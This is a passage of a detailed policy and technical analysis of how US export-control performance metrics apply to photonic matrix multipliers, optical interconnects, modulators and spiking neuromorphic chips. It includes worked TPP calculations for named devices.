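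In a diffractive design, light from each point of a patterned plate spreads out to every detector behind it, so each detector receives a weighted sum of all the inputs. ACCEL, a vision chip from Tsinghua University in Beijing, has plates of 400 × 400 points in front of 1,024 detectors and processes an image in 72 nanoseconds, or about 13.9 million images per second:

160,000 × 1,024 × 13.9 million × 1 = 2,280 trillion MACs per second

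ACCEL updates its inputs far less often than the modulator array does, but its matrix is about six million times larger.

### What limits precision

Light arrives as separate photons at random moments, so even a perfect detector measures a fluctuating signal. Collecting four times as many photons halves the relative fluctuation, which adds one bit of precision. Lightmatter says the energy needed for photonic computing grows exponentially with precision, and in some cases faster.

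Averaging repeated results also slows the multiplier. Meyer and colleagues measured an error of about 19% (about 2.4 effective bits) from a single pass and 11% (3.2 bits) from the average of four, which takes four times as long. With more averaging, the error levels off near 3% (5.1 bits), mainly because the weights are slightly wrong. Even if an official used effective bits to calculate TPP, averaging four passes would reduce it from 0.13 to 0.04, because the speed falls to a quarter while the number of effective bits rises by only about a third.

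Heat from one device in a mesh also disturbs its neighbours, and small errors accumulate as light passes through many devices. A delay set correctly for one wavelength is slightly wrong for others. Wei and colleagues reduced the resulting error from 0.22 to 0.039 over a 40-nanometre range of wavelengths, which raises precision from about 2.2 to 4.7 effective bits if both figures are relative to the whole output. Their correction combines two outputs for each input, each produced with the mesh calibrated at a different wavelength. A single mesh would have to run twice per input, so it would reach this precision at no more than half the speed.

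The possible bit lengths for PACE, a chip from Lightelligence, differ widely. Dumé (2025) reports in *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers* that PACE encodes each of its 64 inputs as light or dark, which is 1 bit. A 64 × 64 array multiplies and adds the inputs, and electronics then compare each result with an 8-bit threshold. The threshold shouldn't determine the bit length because it is applied after the multiplication. The optical weights could determine it, but an official would need to know how many levels each modulator can hold.

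Measured precision may not be a whole number. *LightIN* reports 6.22 bits, which would give the chip a TPP of 11.9. BIS doesn't say whether an exporter may use the fractional value or has to round it up.

### Slow weights, converters and memory

TPP depends on how often a chip can change its inputs but not on how often it can change its weights. The array that Meyer and colleagues built accepts new inputs every nanosecond but takes 62 milliseconds to load a full set of 27 weights, long enough to process 62 million input vectors.

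The 62-millisecond loading delay matters because real networks are much larger than the array. The final layer of one test network has 8,192 inputs and 10 outputs, so a 9 × 3 array has to process it in 3,644 pieces. Loading them one after another takes nearly four minutes, while the optical multiplication for one image takes under four microseconds. For a batch of 400 images, the array would average about 145,000 MACs per second on this layer, compared with a peak of 27 billion. Most of the delay comes from the control electronics, not the modulators, so a version with better electronics could be much faster, but its TPP would be the same.

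Some photonic hardware changes its weights as fast as its inputs. *120 GOPS Photonic tensor core in thin-film lithium niobate for inference* describes a core that has only two modulators and updates its weights 60 billion times per second. It performs one multiplication at a time, and a receiver adds up the products as electric charge. The core therefore performs 60 billion MACs, or 120 billion operations, per second. At 8 bits its TPP is slightly under 1, about twice that of the 9 × 3 array, and it avoids the array's long wait for new weights.

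Converters are another bottleneck. Meyer and colleagues expect the system they built to draw 2.5 watts in continuous use, mostly for converters and amplifiers. That is 0.022 TOPS per watt, compared with about 5.65 for Nvidia's H200, although Nvidia's figure includes multiplications by zero that the chip skips. Larger arrays do more operations per watt, because doubling both sides of a matrix quadruples the multiplications but only doubles the number of converters. The British company Lumai makes this argument for very large matrices in *The Power Of Optical Compute*.

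### Meteor-1 and its 2,560 TOPS

In June 2025 the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics announced Meteor-1, an interferometer mesh that handles more than 100 wavelengths. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, which runs the institute, gave its theoretical peak speed as 2,560 TOPS at a 50-gigahertz optical clock. The TPP would be 2,560 at 1 bit, 5,120 at 2 bits and 20,480 at 8 bits, and the last two exceed the 4,800 threshold in 3A090.

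The researchers tested a 5 × 5 circuit, which with 100 wavelengths and 50 billion updates per second would perform 125 trillion MACs per second, or 250 TOPS. The announced 2,560 TOPS is more than ten times higher and exactly matches a 16 × 16 matrix at the same settings (16 × 16 × 100 × 50 billion × 2 = 2,560 trillion). Counting each complex MAC as four ordinary ones doesn't explain the difference, because it would bring the 5 × 5 circuit only to 1,000 TOPS. The announced figure therefore seems to describe a larger mesh than the one tested.

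*Parallel optical computing capable of 100-wavelength multiplexing* (Yu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that results stayed more than 90% consistent across wavelengths and matrices. But the consistency tests used 20 wavelengths and three random matrices, and the researchers didn't run a neural network on the chip.

| Circuit | Wavelengths | TOPS at 50 GHz | TPP at 2 bits | TPP at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
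| 16 × 16, implied by the announcement | 100 | 2,560 | 5,120 | 20,480 |
| 5 × 5, as tested | 100 | 250 | 500 | 2,000 |
| 5 × 5, as tested | 20 | 50 | 100 | 400 |

All three rows assume the 50-gigahertz clock, so even the last one is not a measured speed.

Future Timeline (2025) called Meteor-1 roughly twice as fast as Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card, which it rated at 1,321 TOPS. That rating includes multiplications by zero that the card skips, which BIS does not count. Without them, the card performs about 660 trillion 8-bit operations per second and has a TPP of about 5,300, more than twice that of the tested circuit at 8 bits.

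A 16 × 16 version would also be hard to keep supplied with data. Sixteen inputs on each of 100 wavelengths, changing 50 billion times per second, would require 80 trillion numbers per second. At 8 bits each, that is 80 terabytes per second, about 12 times the memory bandwidth limit in the January 2026 rule on sales to China. On-chip memory could supply some of this data, but the outputs would need the same amount of bandwidth again.

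If a company advertised the 5 × 5 circuit at "2,560 TOPS", the notes to 3A090 would let an official start from that figure, and the company would have to explain why it was wrong. A later design by Yu, Wan and colleagues puts several photonic cores on one processor, so its TPP would be the sum for all the cores.

### Fixed patterns and ACCEL

ACCEL's speed is closer to a measurement. The designers built the processor and measured its timing, although Tom's Hardware's *China's AI Analog Chip Claimed To Be 3.7X Faster Than Nvidia's A100* (2023) described it as simulated. The 72 nanoseconds per image and the 82% accuracy at telling horses, ambulances and wardrobes apart are both experimental results. The designers calculated the number of operations as 328 million per image, which is almost exactly what it takes to multiply 160,000 inputs by a matrix with 1,024 outputs. Dividing by 72 nanoseconds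 gives 4,550 TOPS, which they round to 4,600.

At 1 bit, 4,600 TOPS falls just short of the 4,800 threshold, and at 2 bits it is nearly double the threshold. It is not obvious from the text which bit length to use. The incoming light has no bit length, the plates have eight depth levels (3 bits), and the electronic weights are 1-bit.

More than 99% of the operations happen in the glass, whose pattern is fixed at manufacture. They count toward TPP only if a fixed pattern performs D = A × B + C. An official could argue that it does, with the light as A and the pattern as B, because the definition doesn't require B to be adjustable. A digital chip can also multiply by weights built into its wiring. The 2022 rule covered units with "zero or more modifiable weights", so fixed weights counted then. If fixed weights never counted, a company could build a trained model into a photonic chip and export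 the chip with a TPP of zero.

The problem with this argument is that it also applies to lenses. A lens can perform a Fourier transform, which breaks an image down into patterns of different fineness. Mathematically, this is equivalent to multiplying the image by a fixed matrix, which has a trillion entries for a one-megapixel image. At 500 images per second, the lens would have a TPP of 8,000 at 8 bits. A digital computer can get the same result with a shortcut that takes roughly 20 million steps per image, about a fifty-thousandth of the trillion MACs in the full multiplication.

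The exporter has the stronger argument for a passive plate. BIS takes the bit length from the inputs to the multiplication, which assumes that two numbers enter a unit, but only light enters the plate. Counting MACs in the glass means counting the operations a digital machine would need to imitate it. A fixed pattern is also of little use for training, the main concern behind the rule, because training means changing the weights. Meyer and colleagues note that fixed designs can be remarkably fast but perform a limited set of operations.

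A modulator array can hold any matrix its user chooses, so its MACs should count even if changing the matrix takes 62 milliseconds.

*Ultrafast silicon photonic reservoir computing engine delivering over 200 TOPS* describes a harder case, a network in which most connections are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the final stage. At 8 bits, 200 TOPS is a TPP of 1,600, the lowest threshold in 3A090. The connections are on a silicon chip, so they are harder to dismiss than a piece of glass, but nobody chose the weights for most of them.

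The TPP that an official would calculate for ACCEL depends on the task and on what counts:

| What counts | TOPS | TPP at 1 bit | TPP at 2 bits | TPP at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optics and electronics, three kinds of object | 4,550 | 4,550 | 9,100 | 36,400 |
| Optics and electronics, ten handwritten digits | 595 | 595 | 1,190 | 4,760 |
| Digital network with the same accuracy | 301 | 301 | 603 | 2,411 |
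| Electronic part alone, three kinds of object | 0.085 | 0.085 | 0.17 | 0.68 |

The speed is lower for digits because the optical layer is smaller and the electronics need ten steps instead of three. The third row uses the designers' own measure, which is the number of operations LeNet, a small digital network, would need to match ACCEL's accuracy. This gives 21.7 million operations per image instead of 328 million.

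The last row is the most relevant to 3A090. In the experiments, the glass plates stood about 14 centimetres apart, with a similar gap in front of the detector chip, so they were not part of an integrated circuit in any ordinary sense. The detector chip measures under 5 mm² and was made on a planar 180-nanometre process. If the plates are not counted, the chip's TPP is below 1 at any plausible bit length, and 3A090 doesn't apply.

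### Photonic processors that run standard networks

Lightmatter's processor has run unmodified versions of ResNet, an image classifier, and BERT, a language model. Ahmed, Baghdadi and colleagues (2025) report in *Universal photonic artificial intelligence acceleration* that the processor nearly matches the precision of electronic hardware for many tasks. Lightmatter compares the processor's accuracy with that of 32-bit floating-point arithmetic and says it didn't need to retrain the networks.

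The processor has four cores of 128 × 128, according to Dumé, so each update takes 65,536 MACs. An official could therefore use the update rate to find out whether the advertised 65.5 TOPS counts each MAC as one operation or two. If the processor makes 500 million updates per second, the figure counts each MAC as two operations and the TPP is 1,048, as assumed so far. If it makes a billion, the figure counts each MAC as one operation and the TPP is 2,096. A chip sold for data centres then falls under 3A090.a if it has 354 mm² or less of non-planar logic.

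The "16-bit" label is also open to interpretation. Lightmatter uses a format called adaptive block floating point, in which a group of numbers shares one scale. If the largest number in a group is 120, the chip stores 120 once and divides every number in the group by it, so 60 becomes 0.5 and 30 becomes 0.25. It then rounds these fractions to a fixed number of digits for the optical multiplication, and digital circuits restore the scale afterwards. Because only the rounded fractions enter the multiplication, the exporter could argue that only their bit length should count, which may be less than 16.

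The chip amplifies the analog result before conversion and divides by the same factor afterward so that small differences are not lost. This improves accuracy without a higher-resolution converter, but it can cut off the largest values. It does not change the inputs or the MAC rate, so it does not affect TPP.

The much smaller array from Meyer and colleagues also runs networks trained on ordinary computers, after some adjustment for noise. It recognised 98.1% of handwritten digits when results were averaged over four passes, and 91% without averaging. It correctly classified 72% of a 400-image sample from a harder set of small colour photographs. The optical part performed at least 97.5% of the computation in each network. The array's TPP at 8 bits is 0.43.

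Lumai has run the largest models. Its Iris Nova server runs versions of Meta's Llama with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, using optics for the matrix calculations and digital processors for control, according to Lumai's *A first for optical compute* (2026). Lumai's *Designed for the Inference Era* advertises matrices of up to 2,048 × 2,048 at a precision equivalent to 4-bit or 8-bit integers, but gives no speed for Iris Nova itself. At 8 bits, an engine with a matrix that large would reach a TPP of 4,800 with only 72 million updates per second. At 4 bits, it would need 143 million.

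Lumai promises that later servers will deliver a million TOPS within 10 kilowatts. At 8 bits that is 8 million TPP, so two such servers would exceed the 12 million that BIS now allows a data centre to provide to Chinese companies without a licence. But Lumai's beams cross open space between optical components, so the engine as a whole probably isn't an integrated circuit. If it isn't, neither 3A090 nor the data-centre limit covers it at any speed, and the exporter would have to check whether 4A004 applies.

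### What governments have said

Public statements about photonic computing chips have mostly concerned funding. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Chinese authorities had named photonic chips and hybrid photonic-electronic accelerators as strategic national priorities, and that Shanghai officials said they had coordinated money from several science programmes. The article presents photonic chips as a way around US export controls, because they could let China rely on its strengths in lasers and fibre optics instead of the most advanced chipmaking equipment. In Britain, a programme director at ARIA, a government-backed research agency, praised Lumai's processors as a possible alternative to conventional AI chips.

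The most direct US statement on controlling photonic hardware is still the mention of photonics in the 2022 version of 3A090, which BIS removed and has not restored. The agency may see little urgency while the available photonic processors are small or still under evaluation. US rules also have limited influence over a chip that a Chinese laboratory designs, makes and uses in China, so how photonic hardware is classified matters more to companies such as Lightmatter that might export it from the United States.

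## Optical links and modulators

Most of the light in an AI data centre is used to carry data, not to compute. An optical transceiver, a small module at the end of a fibre, turns electrical bits into pulses of light, and another transceiver at the far end turns them back. Electronics360's *FCC seeks to ban Chinese optical transceivers* (2026) notes that optical links cover long distances with little signal loss. A photonic matrix multiplier has many of the same parts, including modulators and detectors, but its detectors receive a weighted sum of the inputs, while a link should deliver an exact copy of its input.

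Co-packaged optics, a newer design, puts the parts that convert between electricity and light in the same package as the processor. An accelerator with such links can still do all its arithmetic digitally, and its TPP can be calculated in the usual way. But TPP does not measure the links, which help determine how well many chips work together.

### What TPP leaves out

Suppose a company trains a model with 10 billion weights by giving each chip a copy of the model and a different share of the data. After every step, each chip has a proposed correction for every weight, and the chips must average these corrections before continuing. At two bytes per correction, each chip has 20 gigabytes of corrections. With a common method of averaging, each chip sends about 40 gigabytes and receives about the same amount.

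Links that carry 300 gigabytes per second each way finish the exchange in 0.13 seconds, while links that carry 10 gigabytes per second take 4 seconds. If the arithmetic for each step takes one second and can't overlap with the exchange, chips with the same TPP compute 88% of the time with the fast links and 20% of the time with the slow ones.

Adding faster links to a chip can lower its performance density. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,300 and 700 mm² of non-planar logic has a density of 3.3, so it falls under 3A090.b. If the designer adds a 50 mm² non-planar die to drive optical links, and that die counts as logic, the density drops to 3.07 and the chip no longer falls under 3A090.b. The chip then loses its licence requirement, although the faster links make it more useful for large-scale training.

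The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) knows that links matter. In 2023 it described a typical supercomputer as thousands of cores in one location, joined by a high-speed interconnect such as InfiniBand or Ethernet. The first version of 3A090 also had a test for link speed.

### The 600-gigabyte condition

The Bureau of Industry and Security limited the 2022 entry to chips that had, or were "programmable to have", a total transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The total included data moving in both directions through all the chip's inputs and outputs, except traffic to and from volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. The word "programmable" meant that a manufacturer couldn't avoid the control with a software limit that the buyer could remove.

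But the entry covered only chips that met this condition and also reached a computing score of 4,800. A manufacturer could therefore keep a chip of any speed outside the entry by holding its links slightly below 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia did much the same for its Chinese customers with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with the links between chips slowed to 400 gigabytes per second.

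The examples below are data-centre chips with 800 mm² of non-planar logic:

| Computing score or TPP | Links (gigabytes per second) | Under the 2022 entry | Since November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 | 600 | 3A090 | 3A090.a |
| 16,000 | 590 | outside | 3A090.a |
| 4,700 | 900 | outside | 3A090.b |

Bit length was also a problem in calculating the transfer rate of photonic hardware. Suppose a photonic chip receives 32 analog light signals from another chip and sends 32 back, and each signal changes 10 billion times per second. The chip then transfers 640 billion values per second, which is 640 gigabytes per second at 8 bits per value and 320 at 4 bits. BIS had fixed the bit-length factor at 8 for analog computing, but it gave no equivalent for analog data transfer. One commenter asked how to calculate the rate even for ordinary chips.

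In 2023 BIS removed the link condition, which had let fast chips with slow links escape control, and replaced it with performance density. The disadvantage is that 3A090 now also covers fast chips whose links are too slow for efficient training across many chips.

The less restrictive entry, 3A991.p, still has a link threshold of 150 gigabytes per second, which a chip that only moves data can meet. For example, an optical link chip that carries 100 gigabytes per second each way exceeds the threshold because its total rate is 200 gigabytes per second.

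The 2022 notes to 3A991.p required exporters to use the highest transfer rate that the manufacturer claimed. The entry still has a transfer threshold in the August 2026 text of the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, but its notes now explain only how to count TOPS and give no guidance on measuring the transfer rate.

### A proposal to cap outside links

When BIS removed the 600-gigabyte condition, it also asked whether slow links could justify an exemption. It wanted technical ways to stop buyers from combining large numbers of controlled chips to train the most capable models, while still allowing training on a small or medium scale. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave this example:

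1. A manufacturer sells a product containing a set of AI accelerators, perhaps as many as 256, with their CPUs and network cards.
2. The chips inside the set communicate at full speed.
3. The set can't exchange data with the outside world at more than 1 gigabyte per second in at least one direction.
4. Each device identifies itself to the others with a cryptographic signature. The private key sits in tamperproof hardware, so a buyer can't simply add more devices to the set.

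In the training example, two such sets would each need to send 20 gigabytes after every step. Each set's output is capped at 1 gigabyte per second, so this takes 20 seconds. If a step takes one second to compute, the sets would spend 20 of every 21 seconds waiting, and the buyer would do better to use only one set.

The cap is much less effective if the sets exchange results less often. With one exchange every 100 steps, they would wait 20 seconds after every 100 seconds of computing, or a sixth of the time. Some training methods work this way, though infrequent exchanges can make learning less efficient. The cap also does little to restrict the use of a trained model, because text takes very little space. At four bytes per word fragment, a link of 1 gigabyte per second can carry 250 million fragments each second.

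A cap on the traffic leaving a product has an advantage for analog and photonic accelerators because it doesn't depend on how the chips calculate. An official would measure the digital traffic on the outside link and could ignore the bit length of a current or a light beam inside the product. The measurement would become difficult only if the outside link itself carried analog signals.

BIS asked for designs that would be hard to circumvent, and for estimates of their cost, timing and likely demand. Comments were due by 18 December 2023. The idea appears to have gone no further. Entry 4A090, which covers computers containing 3A090 chips, would also have needed the exemption but had none in August 2026.

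### Equipment that links computers

A separate entry, 4A003.g, covers equipment "specially designed" to combine the performance of digital computers through external connections. In the eCFR, the threshold is a data rate above 2.0 gigabytes per second in one direction on each link. BIS controls this equipment for national security reasons. Exporters need a licence to send it to China but can use an exception for many other destinations.

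Two gigabytes per second is 16 gigabits, which is slow for a modern data centre. A common type of transceiver carries 800 gigabits per second, 50 times the threshold. Whether 4A003.g covers an optical link therefore depends on the wording of the entry, which excludes four kinds of equipment:

- internal connections, such as the backplane that joins circuit boards in a cabinet
- passive connections, which would include a plain optical fibre
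- network access controllers
- communication channel controllers.

An optical engine, the part of a co-packaged design that converts between electricity and light, might transfer 400 gigabytes per second each way. If the manufacturer exports it inside an accelerator's package, the package is one integrated circuit, and its TPP and performance density determine whether 3A090 applies. The optical engine doesn't affect the result, except perhaps by adding to the die area.

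If the manufacturer exports the engine separately, to join accelerators in different servers, 4A003.g could well apply. The engine is active, far exceeds the speed threshold, and is meant to make several computers work as one. The exporter's best argument is the exclusion for communication channel controllers. The regulations' glossary describes such a controller as an interface that controls the flow of digital information and can be built into a computer, which fits at least part of what an optical engine does. An engine that only connects chips within one server would be easier to exclude from 4A003.g, because the connection is internal.

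An ordinary transceiver is less likely to fall under 4A003.g, because its maker designed it for general networking. BIS also said in 2023 that it would not classify a router or switch in Category 4, the part of the list that contains 4A003. Equipment that links computers but isn't designed to combine their performance may instead fall under 4A994.j, which covers data rates above 80 megabytes per second. That paragraph has the same exclusions, but BIS controls it only for anti-terrorism reasons.

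4A003.g also might not apply to a link designed solely for "hybrid computers", because it covers links for "digital computers". Most photonic accelerators work under the control of an ordinary digital computer, so few links would be excluded on this basis.

### Modulators and converters

A modulator changes the strength or phase of a light beam in response to a voltage. Entry 3A001.i covers some modulators "designed for analog signals". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2018 Plenary Decisions Implementation* (2020) sets these limits:

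| Maximum operating frequency | Light lost in the modulator | Half-wave voltage measured at 1 GHz or below | Half-wave voltage measured above 1 GHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 10 GHz, below 20 GHz | 3 decibels or less | below 2.7 volts | below 4 volts |
| 20 GHz or more | 3 decibels or less | below 3.3 volts | below 5 volts |

A modulator has to meet only one of the two voltage limits in its row. The half-wave voltage is what it takes to shift the light by half a wavelength, so a modulator with a low half-wave voltage needs little electrical drive. A loss of 3 decibels means half the light gets through.

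The word "analog" separates light used to send data from light used to compute more clearly than anything in 3A090. A transceiver normally sends data as two or four distinct levels, which is a digital signal. A photonic accelerator usually represents a number as one of many finely spaced brightness levels, which its modulators have to reproduce accurately. Some photonic chips, such as Lightelligence's PACE, instead take inputs that are either light or dark, so the control paragraph probably doesn't cover their input modulators.

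Four hypothetical modulators show how the limits work:

| Modulator | Frequency | Loss | Half-wave voltage at 1 GHz | 3A001.i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast accelerator input | 40 GHz | 2 decibels | 3 volts | covered |
| The same, with more loss | 40 GHz | 4 decibels | 3 volts | outside |
| Slower accelerator input | 5 GHz | 2 decibels | 2 volts | outside |
| Transceiver, digital signals only | 40 GHz | 2 decibels | 3 volts | outside |

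The loss limit excludes many commercial devices. Agiltron, an optical component maker, gives a typical loss of 3 to 7 decibels for lithium niobate modulators, so only those with the lowest loss would meet the limit. Its guidance also lists target values for both analog and digital use, which suggests that the same kind of modulator can serve either purpose. An exporter could therefore find it hard to prove from the hardware alone that a modulator was designed only for digital signals.

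Other modulators are too slow to fall under 3A001.i. In a photonic array that holds its weights fixed while the inputs change, the modulators for the weights may work far below 10 GHz. The lithium niobate core described earlier updates its weights 60 billion times per second, so it needs much faster modulators, which could fall under 3A001.i if their loss and voltage were low enough. Those modulators could then need a licence for export to China, even though the core's TPP of slightly under 1 is thousands of times too low for 3A090.

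This matters mainly when a supplier sells modulators separately, because exporters normally classify a finished accelerator as a whole. Licence requirements also apply to design files and manufacturing instructions for controlled modulators, under 3E001.

The converters around an analog or photonic core can also fall under 3A001. An 8- or 9-bit analog-to-digital converter is covered if it takes more than 1.3 billion samples per second. One photonic system described earlier reads its results at two billion samples per second, so an 8-bit converter for it would exceed that limit. If the converter is on a chip that also stores or processes the data, the exporter has to check another paragraph, 3A001.a.14.

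In a note to this part of the entry, BIS defines a converter's resolution as the number of bits in its digital output and tells exporters not to use the effective number of bits. The note applies only to converters, but it shows that BIS has considered the difference between nominal and effective precision and chosen the nominal figure. In the dispute over bit length in 3A090, an official could cite the note against an exporter who wanted to calculate an analog array's TPP from its effective bits.

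### Proposals on optical transceivers

The main US proposal on optical links concerns imports. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must authorise communications equipment before companies can sell it in the United States. In October 2025 it asked for comments on restricting components. According to PolicyRisk, these could include optical transceivers and semiconductors, especially from companies the FCC already considers a security risk.

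In August 2026 Reuters reported that the FCC was drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese transceivers. Tom's Hardware's *US mulling ban on key Chinese networking tech* says the agency wanted the ban to take effect before the end of the year. Officials feared that Chinese companies could use the transceivers to steal data or disrupt services. Caixin's *U.S. Drafts Ban on Chinese Optical Modules, Exposing Mutual Supply Chain Risks* (2026) says Chinese manufacturers account for more than half of the world's key high-speed optical links.

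Such a ban would depend on what a product is and where it comes from, so officials wouldn't have to measure its speed. I-Connect007 expects that similar restrictions could extend to the optical engines in co-packaged designs. A Chinese photonic accelerator also converts electrical data to light and back, so the definition of a transceiver would have to specify whether such accelerators count.

Cignal AI's *FCC Ban on New Chinese Optical Modules* (2026) rejects the comparison between transceivers and Huawei's telecoms equipment, because a transceiver has no external management connection. That weakens the case that a foreign company could control one remotely, though it doesn't rule out a hidden fault. Cignal AI also warns that China could retaliate by withholding packaging, substrates and other parts that US suppliers need.

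There is little sign that the US plans to control exports of optical links as a class. GII Research's *Optical Interconnect Supply Chain Restructuring* says they face "collateral controls" but no embargo of their own. But China has restricted exports of indium phosphide, a material used in high-speed optical chips, since February 2025. Rallies' *China's InP Export Controls Delay AI Data Center Rollouts* reports that slow licence approvals have delayed shipments, and that the head of the US supplier Coherent raised the problem during a business delegation's visit in June 2026. Photonic processors that use indium phosphide lasers would face the same shortage, whether or not a US control-list entry covers them.

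## Synaptic operations in spiking processors

Most large spiking chips are digital, so there is little doubt about whether they contain "digital processing units" or what bit length their weights have. Their work is harder to measure because makers rate the chips in synaptic operations per second, and a synaptic operation may not be a multiply-accumulate operation (MAC). BIS named "spiking units" in its 2022 definition, but the current formula mentions only MACs.

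### How a spiking neuron works

A spiking neuron stores one number, called its potential, and follows a rule for changing it. For example, a neuron might have three incoming connections with weights of 4, 5 and 1. Its threshold is 8 and its potential starts at 0.

1. Events arrive on the first and third connections. The chip adds their weights, so the potential rises to 5.
2. This is below the threshold, so the neuron sends nothing.
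3. The potential leaks. If it loses a fifth in each time step, it falls to 4.
4. An event arrives on the second connection. The chip adds 5, and the potential rises to 9.
5. The potential has passed the threshold, so the neuron sends an event along its outgoing connections and goes back to 0.

The chip has performed three synaptic operations, one for each weight it added. The leak makes recent events count for more than old ones.

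A conventional layer multiplies each input by its weight. Here an event stands for 1 and no event stands for 0, so with a weight of 5 the product is either 5 or 0. The chip therefore doesn't need a multiplier, because it can add the weight when an event arrives and do nothing otherwise.

Some chips have dedicated circuits for these steps, and others use software. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues, 2026) describes a German-British design with 152 small ARM processors. Every millisecond, each processor goes through the events it received in the previous millisecond, looks up which of its neurons they target, and adds the weights. It then updates the neurons and sends out any new events.

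### Counting one synaptic operation

An official could treat each synaptic operation as a MAC with a one-bit input. In the formula D = A × B + C, A is then the event, B is the weight and C is the potential. For a chip with 8-bit weights and a peak of 1 trillion synaptic operations per second, the longer input has 8 bits, so the TPP would be 2 × 1 × 8 = 16.

An exporter could argue that the chip only adds, so its MAC rate and TPP are both zero. Someone could instead rate the chip by the conventional network it replaces. If 5% of the inputs are active at a time, a conventional chip would perform 20 MACs for each synaptic operation, and the TPP would be 2 × 20 × 8 = 320.

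The less restrictive entry, 3A991.p, starts at 8 TOPS and ignores bit length, so the same choice matters there too:

| How the operation counts | Trillion MACs per second | TPP | TOPS under 3A991.p |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAC with a one-bit input | 1 | 16 | 2 |
| Addition only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dense network at 5% activity | 20 | 320 | 40 |

The exporter's best support for a figure of zero comes from how engineers use the term "multiply-accumulate" (MAC). *NeuroBench* (Yik, Van den Berghe and colleagues, 2023) proposes common benchmarks for brain-inspired computing, and its co-authors include staff of Intel and Innatera. It classifies a synaptic operation as a MAC only if the incoming value can be something other than 0 or 1, so an operation on one-bit events is an accumulate. BIS borrowed the term "multiply-accumulate" from the industry, so the exporter can argue that BIS should accept the industry's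 meaning.

Multiplying by one bit is nearly the same as what a spiking chip does. In a digital circuit, a multiplier for a one-bit input and an 8-bit weight can be a row of eight simple gates that either pass the weight or block it. A conventional accelerator that ran a network with one-bit inputs this way would have a MAC rate. A spiking chip that produced the same sums would not, so its TPP would be zero however fast it ran.

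Even the addition-only count may not be zero. In the example, the chip multiplies the potential by 0.8 to apply the leak and then adds the next weight, an operation of the form A × B + C. A designer can avoid this multiplication by choosing a leak such as one eighth, which the chip can calculate by shifting bits and subtracting. Yik and colleagues leave neuron updates out of their count because the resources an update needs depend on the circuit.

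Rating the chip by the network it replaces has a worse problem, because the result depends on the data and rises as activity falls. With the same hardware, the example chip's TPP is 160 at 10% activity but 1,600, the lowest threshold in 3A090, at 1% activity.

The size of the replaced network varies just as much. In one task set by Yik and colleagues, networks predict a monkey's finger movements from recordings of its brain. For one animal, a spiking network that used 276 synaptic operations per prediction performed as well as a conventional network that used 4,704 MACs, including those with zeros. In another task, recognising spoken words, the spiking network needed about 73 million synaptic operations per second of audio. The conventional network needed 26 million MACs and was more accurate, at 97% against 93% on the first hundred words. If each task's ratio of MACs to synaptic operations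 applied to the example chip, its TPP would be 273 for the finger movements and 5.7 for the words.

The share of active neurons doesn't reliably indicate how much work a chip skips. In the finger-movement network, only 0.3% of neurons were active at a time, but 5.6% of the connections still required an operation, because nearly all of the network's connections carry incoming brain signals. In a conventional network that detects cars and pedestrians, about 37% of the neurons had nonzero outputs, but 87% of the operations were still needed. Yik and colleagues attribute this to layers that rescale the outputs before the next multiplication, which makes zeros nonzero.

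### Whether the dense-matrix rule settles the count

The Bureau of Industry and Security rates chips that can skip zeros by their speed on dense matrices, "without sparsity", but a spiking chip skips zeros all the time.

If every input neuron fires in every step, the example chip has nothing to skip and still performs at most 1 trillion synaptic operations per second, so that is its speed without sparsity. By this argument, the figure of 320 is like the higher speed that GPU makers advertise for sparse matrices, and BIS would disregard it.

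An official who preferred 320 could argue that the rule covers only chips that process both sparse and dense matrices, and a spiking chip may have no matrix mode. The official could also apply the word "dense" to the weights alone. A layer with no zero weights can still receive mostly silent inputs, and the chip then processes a dense weight matrix at the equivalent of 20 trillion MACs per second. But the inputs over many time steps also form a matrix, which is mostly zeros, so it is hard to describe the calculation as one "without sparsity".

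The rule therefore probably eliminates 320. It doesn't settle the choice between 16 and 0, because it covers skipped operations and not whether an addition is a MAC. Of the two, 16 is the better answer, since BIS defines the calculation by a formula and not by the circuit that carries it out. Using 16 also has little effect on exporters today. At 16 per trillion operations, a chip would need to perform 300 trillion synaptic operations per second to reach 4,800.

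The notes to 3A991.p contain no dense-matrix rule. In its 2023 text, the Bureau of Industry and Security says only that the rate is the theoretical peak for multiply-accumulate computation and that it may correspond to the figure on a data sheet. The chip does not compute the MACs it skips, so 2 TOPS is still easier to defend than 40. But a maker that advertises 40 TOPS would have to contradict its own data sheet to claim 2.

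### Events that carry values

Intel's Loihi 2 can send graded spikes, which carry a number. If a spike carries a 3 and the synapse's weight is 5, the chip has to multiply them to raise the neuron's potential by 15. NeuroBench classes this as a multiply-accumulate operation (MAC), and the exporter can no longer claim a TPP of zero.

If an event carries a value, the bit length is that of the value or the weight, whichever is larger. At 1 trillion operations per second with 8-bit weights, the TPP stays at 16 with 4-bit values but rises to 32 with 16-bit values if the chip can sustain that rate. If a chip handles both, its TPP is the higher figure.

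An event can contain numbers that the chip never multiplies. SpiNNaker2's event packets contain a 32-bit code that identifies the sender, which the chip uses to find the right connections. An official who used 32 as the bit length would calculate a TPP four times too high for 8-bit weights. A packet can also carry up to 128 bits of extra data, which might be one number or several. These numbers affect the TPP only if the chip multiplies by them, and then the bit length is that of each number, not the total. One group used the extra data to send error signals while training a spiking network on the chip.

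### Loihi 2 and Hala Point

In 2024 Intel announced Hala Point, a research machine with 1,152 Loihi 2 chips in a case the size of a microwave oven. It has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, and can process 380 trillion 8-bit synapses per second. That is 0.33 trillion per chip, which gives each chip a TPP of 5.3 if every synaptic operation counts as an 8-bit MAC. (Hala Point uses about 122 of the 128 cores on each chip, so a fully used chip might be 5% faster.)

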